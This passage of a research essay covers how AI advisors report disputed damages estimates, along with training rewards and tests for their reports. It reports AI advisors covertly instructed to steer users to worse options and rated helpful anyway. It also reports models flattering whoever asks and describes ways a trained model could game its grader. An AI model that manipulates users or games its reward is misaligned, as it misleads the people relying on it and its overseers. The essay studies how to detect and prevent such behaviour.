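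Users are unlikely to notice by themselves when an advisor is steering them toward a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some of the advisors had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

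These remedies work best if the advisor first asks for the judge's provisional view of each disputed assumption, then shows the menu with a reason for every option, and gives its own preference last, only where it has evidence about the case. If the advisor speaks first, it can no longer learn what the judge thought independently, and disclosing more later won't recover that view.

### Long menus, convenient rows and weak assumptions

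A judge with 20 disputed issues may not read 20 menus, even short ones. The step-by-step layout of the conceptual multiverse could help, because a judge who first settles on retirement at 62 then needs to see only three figures, one for each discount rate. But a shorter menu gives the advisor more power, because the reader relies on the advisor's choice of forks. A note listing the omitted forks and how much each one changes the figure lets a party object to that choice. The social cost of carbon table would have been more informative with such a note on domestic harm.

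A menu also helps people who already know what answer they want. The worker's lawyer can quote $1.50 million and the defendant's lawyer $0.89 million, and both can say their figure came from a neutral advisor. AI agents can be just as selective, as Claude Code was when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it for the results that best fitted a hypothesis.

One safeguard is to settle the assumptions before anybody sees the figures. The advisor could give the judge the arguments and evidence about retirement, ask for a finding, and only then show the loss. It could still tell the judge beforehand that between $0.15 million and $0.30 million depends on the answer, so that the judge knows how much care the question deserves. This works only partly for the retirement age, since anyone can work out that a longer career means a larger loss. It would work better for technical choices, such as whether to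 calculate truck prices in pounds or euros, because few judges could guess whether a given choice would raise or lower the figure.

Even without this safeguard, the other side can see which row a lawyer has quoted and attack the assumptions behind it.

False balance is harder to avoid, because a table gives every row the same space, however weak the assumption behind it. In the worker's menu, the rates of 0%, 1% and 3% look equally well supported, although 0% and 3% are minority choices among forensic economists. If a menu doesn't show such differences, each side gains by hiring an expert with an extreme assumption, because that assumption gets its own row. The same incentive makes it risky for courts to award the midpoint between two claims.

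The advisor can leave out options that nobody could defend, as analysts do in a multiverse analysis, and tell the judge what it left out and why. It can show evidence of support, such as the survey results, next to each remaining option. Expert opinion can help the judge weigh the options, though it isn't proof and surveys go out of date.

The advisor's own leanings can still affect which options it treats as defensible. No menu can avoid this completely, but choosing the options is a narrower decision than choosing a figure, and either side can dispute it. On questions of fact, good evidence should remove options. If the worker had already signed an agreement to retire at 62, for example, the column for 67 belongs in a note. Evidence cannot remove a row in the same way when the question is one of value, such as whether an injured person should have to bear investment risk, so that row should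 stay unless the law rules it out.

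## Training models to report disputed estimates

The reader of an assumption menu depends on the advisor's choice of rows and reasons, and a model learns how to make those choices largely through training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A developer therefore has to decide what makes a good report of a disputed estimate, then find a reward function that scores good reports above bad ones.

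### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed "historical counterfactuals" among the questions that may have no definitive answer, and told models to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does. For uncertain quantities, models should use round numbers and words such as "about", and they may give ranges. They should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. For the 40-year-old warehouse worker, a model could therefore say "between about $1.1 million and $1.6 million" but should leave out "with 80% probability".

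Under that version, models should also consider stating their assumptions so that the user can correct them. On topics with several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. A model following this rule would tell the judge that 0% and 3% are minority choices for the 42-year-old's discount rate.

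These rules leave the main decisions open, including how many assumptions to list and which figure to put first. OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Nobody can place an estimate of lost earnings in that ranking, because the true figure can't be observed. Even where the truth is known, the ranking doesn't determine how probable an answer should be before a model states it without hedging. If the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, a confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, the threshold rises to 75%.

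OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the context of a request can be enough to override a "guideline", while only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness or objectivity. Expressing uncertainty was a guideline in the October 2025 version of the Spec, so a model might hedge less for a lawyer who writes brisk, confident messages, even if the lawyer never asked it to.

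According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". How models handle premises matters for questions like the one Schopf asked Copilot, because that question took the counterfactual part for granted.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, so that models can handle situations no rule anticipated. The constitution's high standards of honesty rule out inventing a figure or hiding a known dispute, but still allow a point estimate, a range or a menu of estimates. Anthropic also has Claude write training examples and rank possible responses, so the kinds of reports one model writes and ranks highly can shape how the next model reports.

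Neither company claims its models fully behave as these documents describe. OpenAI adds that different behaviours, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, often need different training techniques.

### When approval is the reward

One common way to train a model is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Although most people can tell whether a report is clear, few can tell whether an 80% range is too narrow. When the estimate is counterfactual, they also have no true value to compare the range with.

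Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response a strength s and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)). If 60% of people prefer a single figure to a menu of estimates, the single figure's strength is higher by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A model trained only to maximise this strength will give everyone the single figure, including the 40% who preferred the menu.

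*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people prefer in a data analysis. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, who submitted their own data and questions and chose between full reports by two AI models without knowing which model had written which. After adjustment for the models and other features of the reports, a one-standard-deviation increase in a report's lead over its rival in the number of charts and diagrams multiplied its odds of winning by 1.68. The multiplier for tables was 1.58, and extra words made no clear difference.

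Three AI judges then reviewed 500 of the pairs, and each agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more charts in 70% of cases, compared with an average of 57% for the judges. In their written explanations, the judges favoured reports that stated confidence intervals, diagnostic checks and limitations.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report 41% of the time, while the three judges picked it between 68% and 78% of the time. The comparison is biased in the judges' favor because they decided which report was more correct, and 37 pairs are too few to distinguish the users' choices from chance. In one disagreement, a user preferred a report with stronger charts, while two of the judges praised the other report for explaining that a non-significant result is not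 evidence of no difference. A court in a cartel case needs the same explanation when an estimated overcharge is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A model trained on the users' votes might learn to use good charts to make a weak estimate look stronger. A model trained on the AI judges' preferences might instead learn to add too many caveats. Sun and colleagues warn that a scoring scheme that heavily rewards limitations and qualifications can undervalue insight and clear communication. A judge reading 12 caveats may also miss the one about retirement age. The researchers suggest combining human votes with automated checks, but they haven't trained a model that way.

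The preference for tables is mildly encouraging, because an assumption menu is a table. But the experiment didn't compare menus with single figures, and a model could satisfy the same preference with unnecessary tables.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a simple example. Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability q that its answer is right. Its penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is:

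p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, without squaring, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would push it towards false certainty.

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, so a model gets no penalty for guessing and sounding sure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

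The MIT researchers' alternative, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence as a number. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
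| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model that honestly states its confidence, p, scores p² on average, or 0.49 at 70% confidence and 0.81 at 90%, so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason about distributions of answers, notes that the MIT researchers proved that a particular class of proper scoring rules rewards both honest confidence and accuracy.

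Some proper scoring rules lack the double incentive to answer correctly and state confidence honestly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, it gains an average of 0.5 points for correctness and loses 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty, for a total of −0.19. It would score higher, at exactly 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the Brier version, the honest answer scores an average of 0.25, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0.

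In the MIT experiments, RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. It also did better than separate classifiers trained to rate the answers afterwards. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses partway through its reasoning.

*SanSi* (2026) applies a related reward to a model that chooses from fixed options and compares this with ordinary training on the known answers. The paper measures calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In three repeated runs, calibration error was 0.06 to 0.09 with the reward and 0.08 to 0.10 without it, while accuracy was about 72% either way. The improvement is small, perhaps because ordinary training on known answers already discourages false confidence.

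These experiments all used questions with checkable answers. Training a model the same way to give ranges for damages is a proposal, and the natural reward would be the interval score with its sign reversed. The developer would have to score percentages or logarithms instead of dollars. Otherwise a 1% miss on a $100 million cartel claim would count as much as a 100% miss on a $1 million wage claim, and the largest cases would dominate the training.

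### Whether hedging words carry information

OpenAI's default favours phrases such as "I think" over percentages, which helps the reader only if the model uses each phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. A model's "probably" had to express roughly the same level of confidence each time, but it didn't have to match how people use the word.

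To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged the confidence levels of the sentences containing each phrase. If the average for "it is likely" was 0.8 on one set of questions, it should be 0.8 on others.

Within one set of questions, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so swapping one hedge for another conveyed little.

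Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for a smaller Qwen model. For most of the models, then, a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge but should not infer much from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

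Perfectly consistent hedges would still miss some disputes, because the method treats a model as confident when it keeps giving the same answer. Codex did this in Gao and Xiao's study, where it measured trading volume in shares by default. An advisor's stated confidence therefore can't replace a statement of its assumptions.

### Where the right answers could come from

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but everyday records contain only the outcome of the choice that was made. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message sent to one department, which reveals whether that department was the right one but not which other department would have been. Where the right answer is known, as in that paper's synthetic data, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly.

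In real life, randomised trials come closest to showing what would have happened under the other choice. A developer could give the model records of people who chose whether to take a training course, ask for the course's average effect, and score the answer against unseen results from a randomised trial of the same course. Over many trials, the model might learn how far off comparisons between volunteers and non-volunteers tend to be. This is a proposal, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. When Ning and colleagues tested a model's forecasts of machine-learning experiments, its ranges were far too narrow.

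A trial's result includes sampling error, so training a model to predict trial results can make its ranges for the true effect too wide. Suppose a course raises employment by exactly 5 points, and the trial's standard error is 3 points. Four in five such trials would report an effect within about 3.8 points of the truth. Even a model that predicted the true effect exactly would have to give a range of 1.2 to 8.8 points to cover 80% of the reported results, so training would teach it to add the trials' sampling error to its own uncertainty. The developer can avoid this by using very large trials, or by having the model give a range for the true effect and adding the known sampling error to that range before scoring it against the trial's result.

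Trials also measure average effects, but a court needs to know the effect on one worker. And nobody runs trials of cartels or workplace injuries, so a model trained on trials of job courses would be just as confident in fields where its estimates had never been tested.

Simulated worlds don't have these gaps, because the designer knows both outcomes for every person. Leban and colleagues built such worlds to test models, and developers could train models on similar ones. Developers can include questions that the data cannot answer, like the one about irrigation and erosion, and reward the model for declining to answer them. They can also reward correct bounds. In the training-course example, a program can check whether the model gives the range that each set of assumptions implies, even if nobody knows which assumptions are true.

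A model trained on simulations may treat the designer's assumptions as facts about the world. Suppose that in 1 of every 10 simulated courses, the people who sign up would have found work anyway. A model could ignore this possibility in every answer and still achieve 90% coverage, as long as its ranges contained the truth for the other nine. The problem could be far more common among real courses that people choose for themselves, and the simulation can't reveal how much more. Combining simulators from designers who disagree might help, but would still cover only the possibilities that those designers had thought of.

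Developers could use past disputes to teach a model which assumptions competent people contest. The truck judgment describes the experts' main disagreements and the arguments on each side. A developer could give a model the evidence without the judgment and check whether it identifies the currency issue and the financial crisis. Human analyses can also reveal methods a model overlooks, such as the common one that none of Gao and Xiao's agents tried. This too is a proposal, and it depends on using judgments the model has not already read.

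The sum awarded would be a poor training target. If the developer treated the tribunal's 5% as the true overcharge, the model would learn to predict what tribunals award, and it might learn to favour the midpoint between two experts' estimates. Reported disputes are also an unusual sample, because parties settle many claims before trial and argue only about the choices that their experts noticed and they could afford to contest. A choice may therefore be open to dispute even if the record shows no disagreement about it.

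### Rewarding the choice of rows

Better training data would not by itself get advisors to report menus. Suppose an advisor thinks the 42-year-old was equally likely to retire at 62 or 67, which puts the loss at either $1.08 million or $1.32 million. It can report the two losses with a probability of 50% each, or it can report a menu that lists the loss for each retirement age. Both reports imply the same probabilities for the loss, so any scoring rule applied to the loss gives them the same score, even though only the menu shows the judge that the question to decide is the retirement age.

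Asking the model for a probability at each fork would separate the two reports, but only on questions with a factual answer. Whether an injured person should have to bear investment risk is not such a question, because no outcome will settle it.

A developer could base the model's reward on the menu itself, scored with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade a response. The rubric described in the rest of this section is an untested proposal. The grader would have a list of forks, hidden from the model being trained, taken from opposing experts' reports or from a multiverse analysis. The grader would check that the menu covers the forks that matter, that rerunning the calculation reproduces each figure, and that supporters of each option would accept the reason given for it.

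To decide which forks matter, the grader could credit each one with the amount it moves the figure and subtract a fixed charge for the reader's time. With a charge of $0.10 million per fork, menus built from the 42-year-old's four forks score as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Forks in the menu | Credit | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Discount rate and retirement age | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
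| All four | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The penalty discourages trivial rows, which would otherwise be the easiest way to look thorough. Developers should judge how large to make it by watching people use menus and seeing how much they can absorb. The grader should also merge rows that depend on the same choice.

This scoring scheme creates a new incentive to exaggerate how much a fork matters. A model that replaced the discount rates of 0% and 3% with the most extreme ones in the 2017 survey would raise its credit for the same fork from 0.46 to 1.56. The grader therefore has to fix the options in advance or credit only those with real support, such as the middle half of survey answers. The choice of options also affects which fork the model learns to put first.

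A model can also avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges in each row, and a rubric that only checks whether a range contains the expert's figure would reward this. The developer can discourage it by mixing in questions with known answers and applying the interval score to those, provided the model can't tell which questions they are. Otherwise, the model may give careful ranges on the scored questions and very wide ones on the rest.

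Boilerplate caveats may be the hardest to control, especially with an AI grader, since the judges in *DSArena* tended to favour stated limitations. "This estimate depends on assumptions about future earnings" is true of every wage claim. A grader could test a caveat by moving it into the report on a different case, and give it no credit if it fits there just as well. "Retirement at 62 instead of 67 lowers the loss by $0.24 million" would not fit another worker's report, and it tells the judge in this worker's case how much the retirement age changes the loss.

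Adding the rubric to a score for human approval would let a model make up for a missing fork with better charts. A safer method would be to require every report to pass the checks first, then use readers' votes to choose among those that pass. The votes would still shape the wording and layout, which readers judge well, without rewarding a model for leaving out the retirement age.

Whoever writes the hidden list of forks also decides what the model learns to treat as disputed. If the list for wage claims omits investment risk, the trained model may leave it out of every case it handles, and neither a proper scoring rule nor a user's vote would reveal the omission. Having experts from opposing sides write the lists would make such omissions less likely, since each side has a reason to name the assumptions the other would rather omit.

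## Testing how a model reports disputed estimates

A developer can't check an advisor's damages reports against the true loss, and the nearest substitute is the sum a court awarded. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tested whether models could predict awards for non-financial harm at the European Court of Human Rights. The models often gave reasoning that looked plausible but amounts that were badly off. In some cases with several applicants, a model multiplied a per-person sum by the number of applicants, although the court had set one total for the case. Even with better prompting, the models did not reliably beat a guess of the median award from earlier cases.

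A model could match every award and still hide the assumption that the parties disputed. The alternative is to check properties that a good report has whatever the truth is:

| Test | What a good report does | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted number | Stays the same when an irrelevant figure in the request changes | Experiments on general knowledge, sentencing and grading |
| Swapped sides | Gives both parties the same figures and options | Experiments on personal quarrels, court summaries and data reports |
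| Stated assumptions | Calculates correctly from the assumptions it names | A small study of four models using medical research |
| Missing forks | Includes the forks that matter most | Methods for finding forks, but the comparison is a proposal |

The versions described below for damages reports are also proposals. An advisor that answered "$1 million" to every question would pass the first two tests, so developers need to run all four.

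### Planting a number

The tester gives the model the same case twice and changes only an irrelevant figure. In one version, the lawyer mentions an unrelated award of $0.5 million. In the other, the unrelated award is $5 million. The anchoring index compares the change in the answer with the change in the anchor:

index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

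If the model answers $1.4 million after the high anchor and $1.0 million after the low one, the index is ln(1.4) / ln(10), or about 0.15. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answer rose in proportion to the anchor. Based on their median awards, the Ohio judges who heard about television awards of $150,000 or $10 million had an index of about 0.17.

A low index is good only if the number is irrelevant. The tester should therefore also change something that matters, such as the worker's salary. Doubling the salary should double the loss, which gives an index of 1.

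*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking for several estimates makes models less sensitive to anchors. The 50 questions had known answers, and the anchors were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts asked for one estimate, and others asked for five with weights, which Jhang then averaged. When the prompt presented the anchor as a random number, asking for five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's index of sensitivity to the anchor from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. These are descriptive averages, not formal tests, but they suggest that developers should try the method on their own model before adopting it.

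GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices when they gave a single estimate. That result may not carry over to damages. GPT-6.1 Sol could already produce many of the answers without the planted figure, and a model that can recall the right figure can give it despite a planted one. Damages estimates have no recorded answer to recall, because nobody can observe what a worker would have earned.

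Jhang's later experiments suggest that models are more accurate when they work through the calculation than when they list several guesses. On probability problems, four models had an average error of 5.1 percentage points when they gave a single answer and 10.5 when they gave several weighted candidate answers. When the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic, the average error fell to 0.8.

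*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted the dice experiment that Englich and colleagues had run with lawyers. It tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Before each shoplifting case, the prompt stated the sum of two dice. Across 500 responses for each sum, the average sentence was 6.3 months when the sum was 2 and 6.8 months when it was 12.

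The lawyers' average sentence was 5.28 months after seeing a sum of 3 and 7.81 months after seeing a sum of 9. Jev's averages were 6.25 and 6.55 months. That gives an index of 0.36 for the lawyers and 0.04 for Jev. The comparison is loose because Jev had to answer on a scale from three to nine months, and its sentence was an average weighted by the probability it gave each option.

The same study shows why a test needs unfamiliar cases. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses but got an edited version wrong in all 500. A damages test built from textbook examples could similarly overstate a model's ability.

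### Graders and test designs that mislead

Developers often use AI models to grade reports, and seeing an earlier score can influence the grade a model gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and had previously scored below 4. The researchers had chosen the earlier scores at random.

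The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, which lowered Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points. The researchers tried a warning to disregard the note and step-by-step reasoning in one case, and neither reduced the total effect.

Graders may drift towards earlier scores partly because they learn that somebody has already rejected the text, and not only because they anchor on the number. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' closer checks, adding a note with an earlier score mattered much more than the exact score in it. Under either explanation, a grader should see each report without its earlier marks.

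The design of an anchoring test can also determine its result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presented it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Depending on the version chosen, a developer could truthfully report that models behave like people, ignore anchors or move away from them.

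Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The plan would include the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding answers and a record of any pilot tests. When testing an advisor, the developer should also report how much the index varies across several reasonable wordings of the prompt. A single index of 0.15 is not very informative if a small change to the prompt raises it to 0.6.

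### Swapping sides

In the second test, the model receives the same file twice, once with a request from the injured worker's lawyer and once with a request from the insurer's lawyer. The tester compares the figures, the rows in each menu and their order.

Suppose the advisor tells the 42-year-old worker's lawyer that the loss is $1.32 million and tells the insurer's lawyer $1.08 million. The two sides' own experts estimate $1.50 million and $0.89 million. One possible index divides the advisor's gap by the experts' gap, using logarithms as before:

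ln(1.32 / 1.08) / ln(1.50 / 0.89) ≈ 0.38

The advisor would then reproduce 38% of the disagreement between experts the parties hired. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses a similar logarithmic score to measure how much more a model agrees with a statement when the user leans towards it than when the user leans against it.

Models do take on the asker's point of view. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, found that models could adopt a client's version of events and invent legal support for it. Typically, a memo covered the client's facts but failed to correct the disputed ones against the court record. The swapped-sides test doesn't need a court record, because each report can be checked against the other.

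Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave each model 1,000 personal quarrels, described once from each party's side, and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. DeepSeek told both parties they were not in the wrong in 82.3% of the quarrels when used through the programming interface for developers, but in only 43.0% when used through its consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both parties more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. A court should test the product its judges will use, because results from the programming interface may not apply to it.

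Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between agents with opposing beliefs even when every agent had to estimate the same quantity. The agents' explanations show one way this can happen. Two agents found nearly the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated this link as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. A tester should check whether the advisor makes corrections for only one side.

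Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model four summaries of results and told it either to look only for flaws or to build the strongest positive case. An AI judge then compared each report with the correct reading of the data. The table gives the share of 30 reports that reached a wrong conclusion:

| What the data showed | Told to find flaws | Told to find support |
|---|---|---|
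| A clear effect | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with plenty of data | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 70% | 100% |

Most of the reports counted in the 100% declined to claim a positive effect, but they treated the lack of evidence as good evidence of no effect. The 100% therefore does not mean that the model told users what they wanted to hear.

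The reports changed in tone more often than in substance. Of the reports written under the instruction to find flaws, the judge marked at least 83% on every dataset as having a changed tone. Its labels are not fully reliable, though. For the clear effect, it classified all 30 critical reports as changed only in tone, but also marked 29 of them as factually wrong. Testers should still compare the wording of conclusions as well as the figures, because when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to favour a hypothesis, its verdicts changed far more than its estimates.

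To compare the rows, a tester could adapt the method in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025). In that study, two models summarised 200 Swiss court decisions for readers in different legal roles. Another model listed the facts in each decision, labelled those that helped or hurt one side, and checked which ones each summary included. The bias score is the share of helpful facts included minus the share of harmful ones included. If a menu included four of five defensible options that favour the worker but only two of five that favour the insurer, it would score 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. An even-handed advisor would get the same score whoever asked.

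Cho and colleagues found that the summaries tended to select material that suited the reader's role. But the prompts for most of the lawyers' summaries asked for arguments supporting the client, so the models were partly following instructions. A lawyer may also legitimately ask an AI advisor for the best case for a client, and the two sides should then get different answers, so the test applies only when both sides ask for an estimate.

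Testers also need to control for the order in which a request presents the positions. In one task from Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme came second, but only 65.6% of the time when it came first. If the worker's lawyer always describes the worker's position first, an order effect can look like bias towards the asker. The tester should run each side's request with the positions in both orders.

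The gap may also disadvantage the person asking. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models named lower prices as sellers than as buyers, the opposite of what people usually do. An advisor that gave the worker's lawyer the lower figure would fail the test just as clearly, so testers should record the direction of the gap.

### Checking the arithmetic

A program can recalculate every cell in a menu and check that a later retirement never lowers the loss and that a higher discount rate never raises it. The tester should run the advisor's code, since models' explanations do not always match their code.

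The E-value provides a harder example, because it requires a statistical formula. It measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. In the training-course example, 60% of those who took the course found work, compared with 40% of the others, so the risk ratio is 1.5. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here that gives 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. If motivation was linked equally strongly to taking the course and to finding work, both risk ratios would have to be at least about 2.37 for it to account for the whole gap. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

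In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models the results of four published health studies and asked for 11 E-values without providing the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right. DeepSeek V3's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. The studies had published their E-values, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

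Testers should also recalculate the answer key. An analyst must invert a risk ratio below 1 before calculating its E-value, but the formula that Xiang and colleagues print omits this step. For a ratio of 0.94, the formula gives 1.18, although their table lists the correct value of 1.32.

The models also rated how likely a hidden cause was to explain each result, choosing "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". The three models with perfect arithmetic disagreed on 3 of the 11 verdicts. For an E-value of 3.69 in a study of smoking and lung disease, ChatGPT and Claude answered "unlikely" and Gemini answered "possibly". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time.

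These disagreements are about how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be, so an arithmetic test can't settle them. An advisor could report the E-value, name the most likely hidden causes and leave that judgment to the court. All four models could suggest reasonable candidates, such as exposure to dust at work in the smoking study.

### Finding what the menu left out

A developer could test whether an advisor leaves out analytic choices by running many independent analyses of the same case, listing the choices on which they differ, and comparing that list with the choices the advisor presents. Methods for finding these choices exist, but using them to score an advisor's list is a proposal.

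The score could weight each fork by how far it moves the figure, as the training rubric does. For the 42-year-old, a menu that lists only the discount rate covers 61% of the total movement from the four forks, and adding the retirement age raises that to 92%.

Each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 100 runs would cost about $170. The runs should use models from different companies, and the list of forks should also draw on human analyses.

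A large set of runs can also show whether an advisor's main figure is unusual. Miao and colleagues applied their m-value to human researchers' analyses of immigration and found that 13.5% of those analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the possibilities the agents had mapped. An advisor whose main figures fell in that range much more than 5% of the time would need to explain why.

The runs can't reveal a fork that is missing from all of them. The developer could test for this by adding one to the file, for example in a doctor's letter saying that the worker had a bad knee before the accident and would probably have had to leave warehouse work by 55. A good advisor would then add an option for early retirement to the menu instead of producing the same table as before.

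An AI grader could compare the menu with the list of forks, but it should not decide alone whether the menu is balanced. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. On claims whose evidence the benchmark classed as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 one-sided verdicts, 23 of them after listing such evidence. A safer method is to ask the grader whether each fork appears in the menu and let a program add up the score.

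### A trial of the three formats

These tests measure the advisor's report, not whether a judge decides better with a point estimate, a range or a menu. A randomised trial could compare the three directly.

Participants would read the 42-year-old's file and write down a provisional award. Each would then see one of three reports based on the same calculations:

- a point estimate of $1.32 million
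- a range of $0.89 million to $1.50 million
- the menu of six figures, with a reason for each option

They would then set a final award and explain it. The trial would record four main outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's figure | Gap between the final award and $1.32 million, in all three groups | Following the figure is right if the evidence supports it |
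| Agreement between deciders | Spread of final awards within each group | People who copy the same figure agree with each other |
| Naming the deciding assumption | Ask what would change the award most, and what the award would be if the worker had retired at 65 | The menu shows part of the answer |
| Time | Minutes from opening the report to the final award | A quick decision may be a careless one |

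To distinguish good judgment from copying, the trial should also vary the evidence. Half of the files would show that most of the worker's colleagues retired at 62, and the other half that most retired at 67, while the three reports stayed the same. At a 1% discount rate, participants who accept the evidence should award about $0.24 million less when the file shows retirement at 62. If awards hardly differ between the two versions among people who saw the point estimate, they relied on the AI's figure instead of the evidence.

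The trial could fill another gap by counting how many people in the range group, who get no best guess, award the midpoint of about $1.20 million.

Such a trial would need about 175 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two formats. Detecting a difference of that size in how strongly people respond to the evidence under each format would take about 700 per format. Few courts could supply that many judges, so researchers might start with law students and then repeat the main comparison with a smaller group of judges.

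The researchers should also use a second case with many small forks and no dominant one, where a range may work better than a menu.
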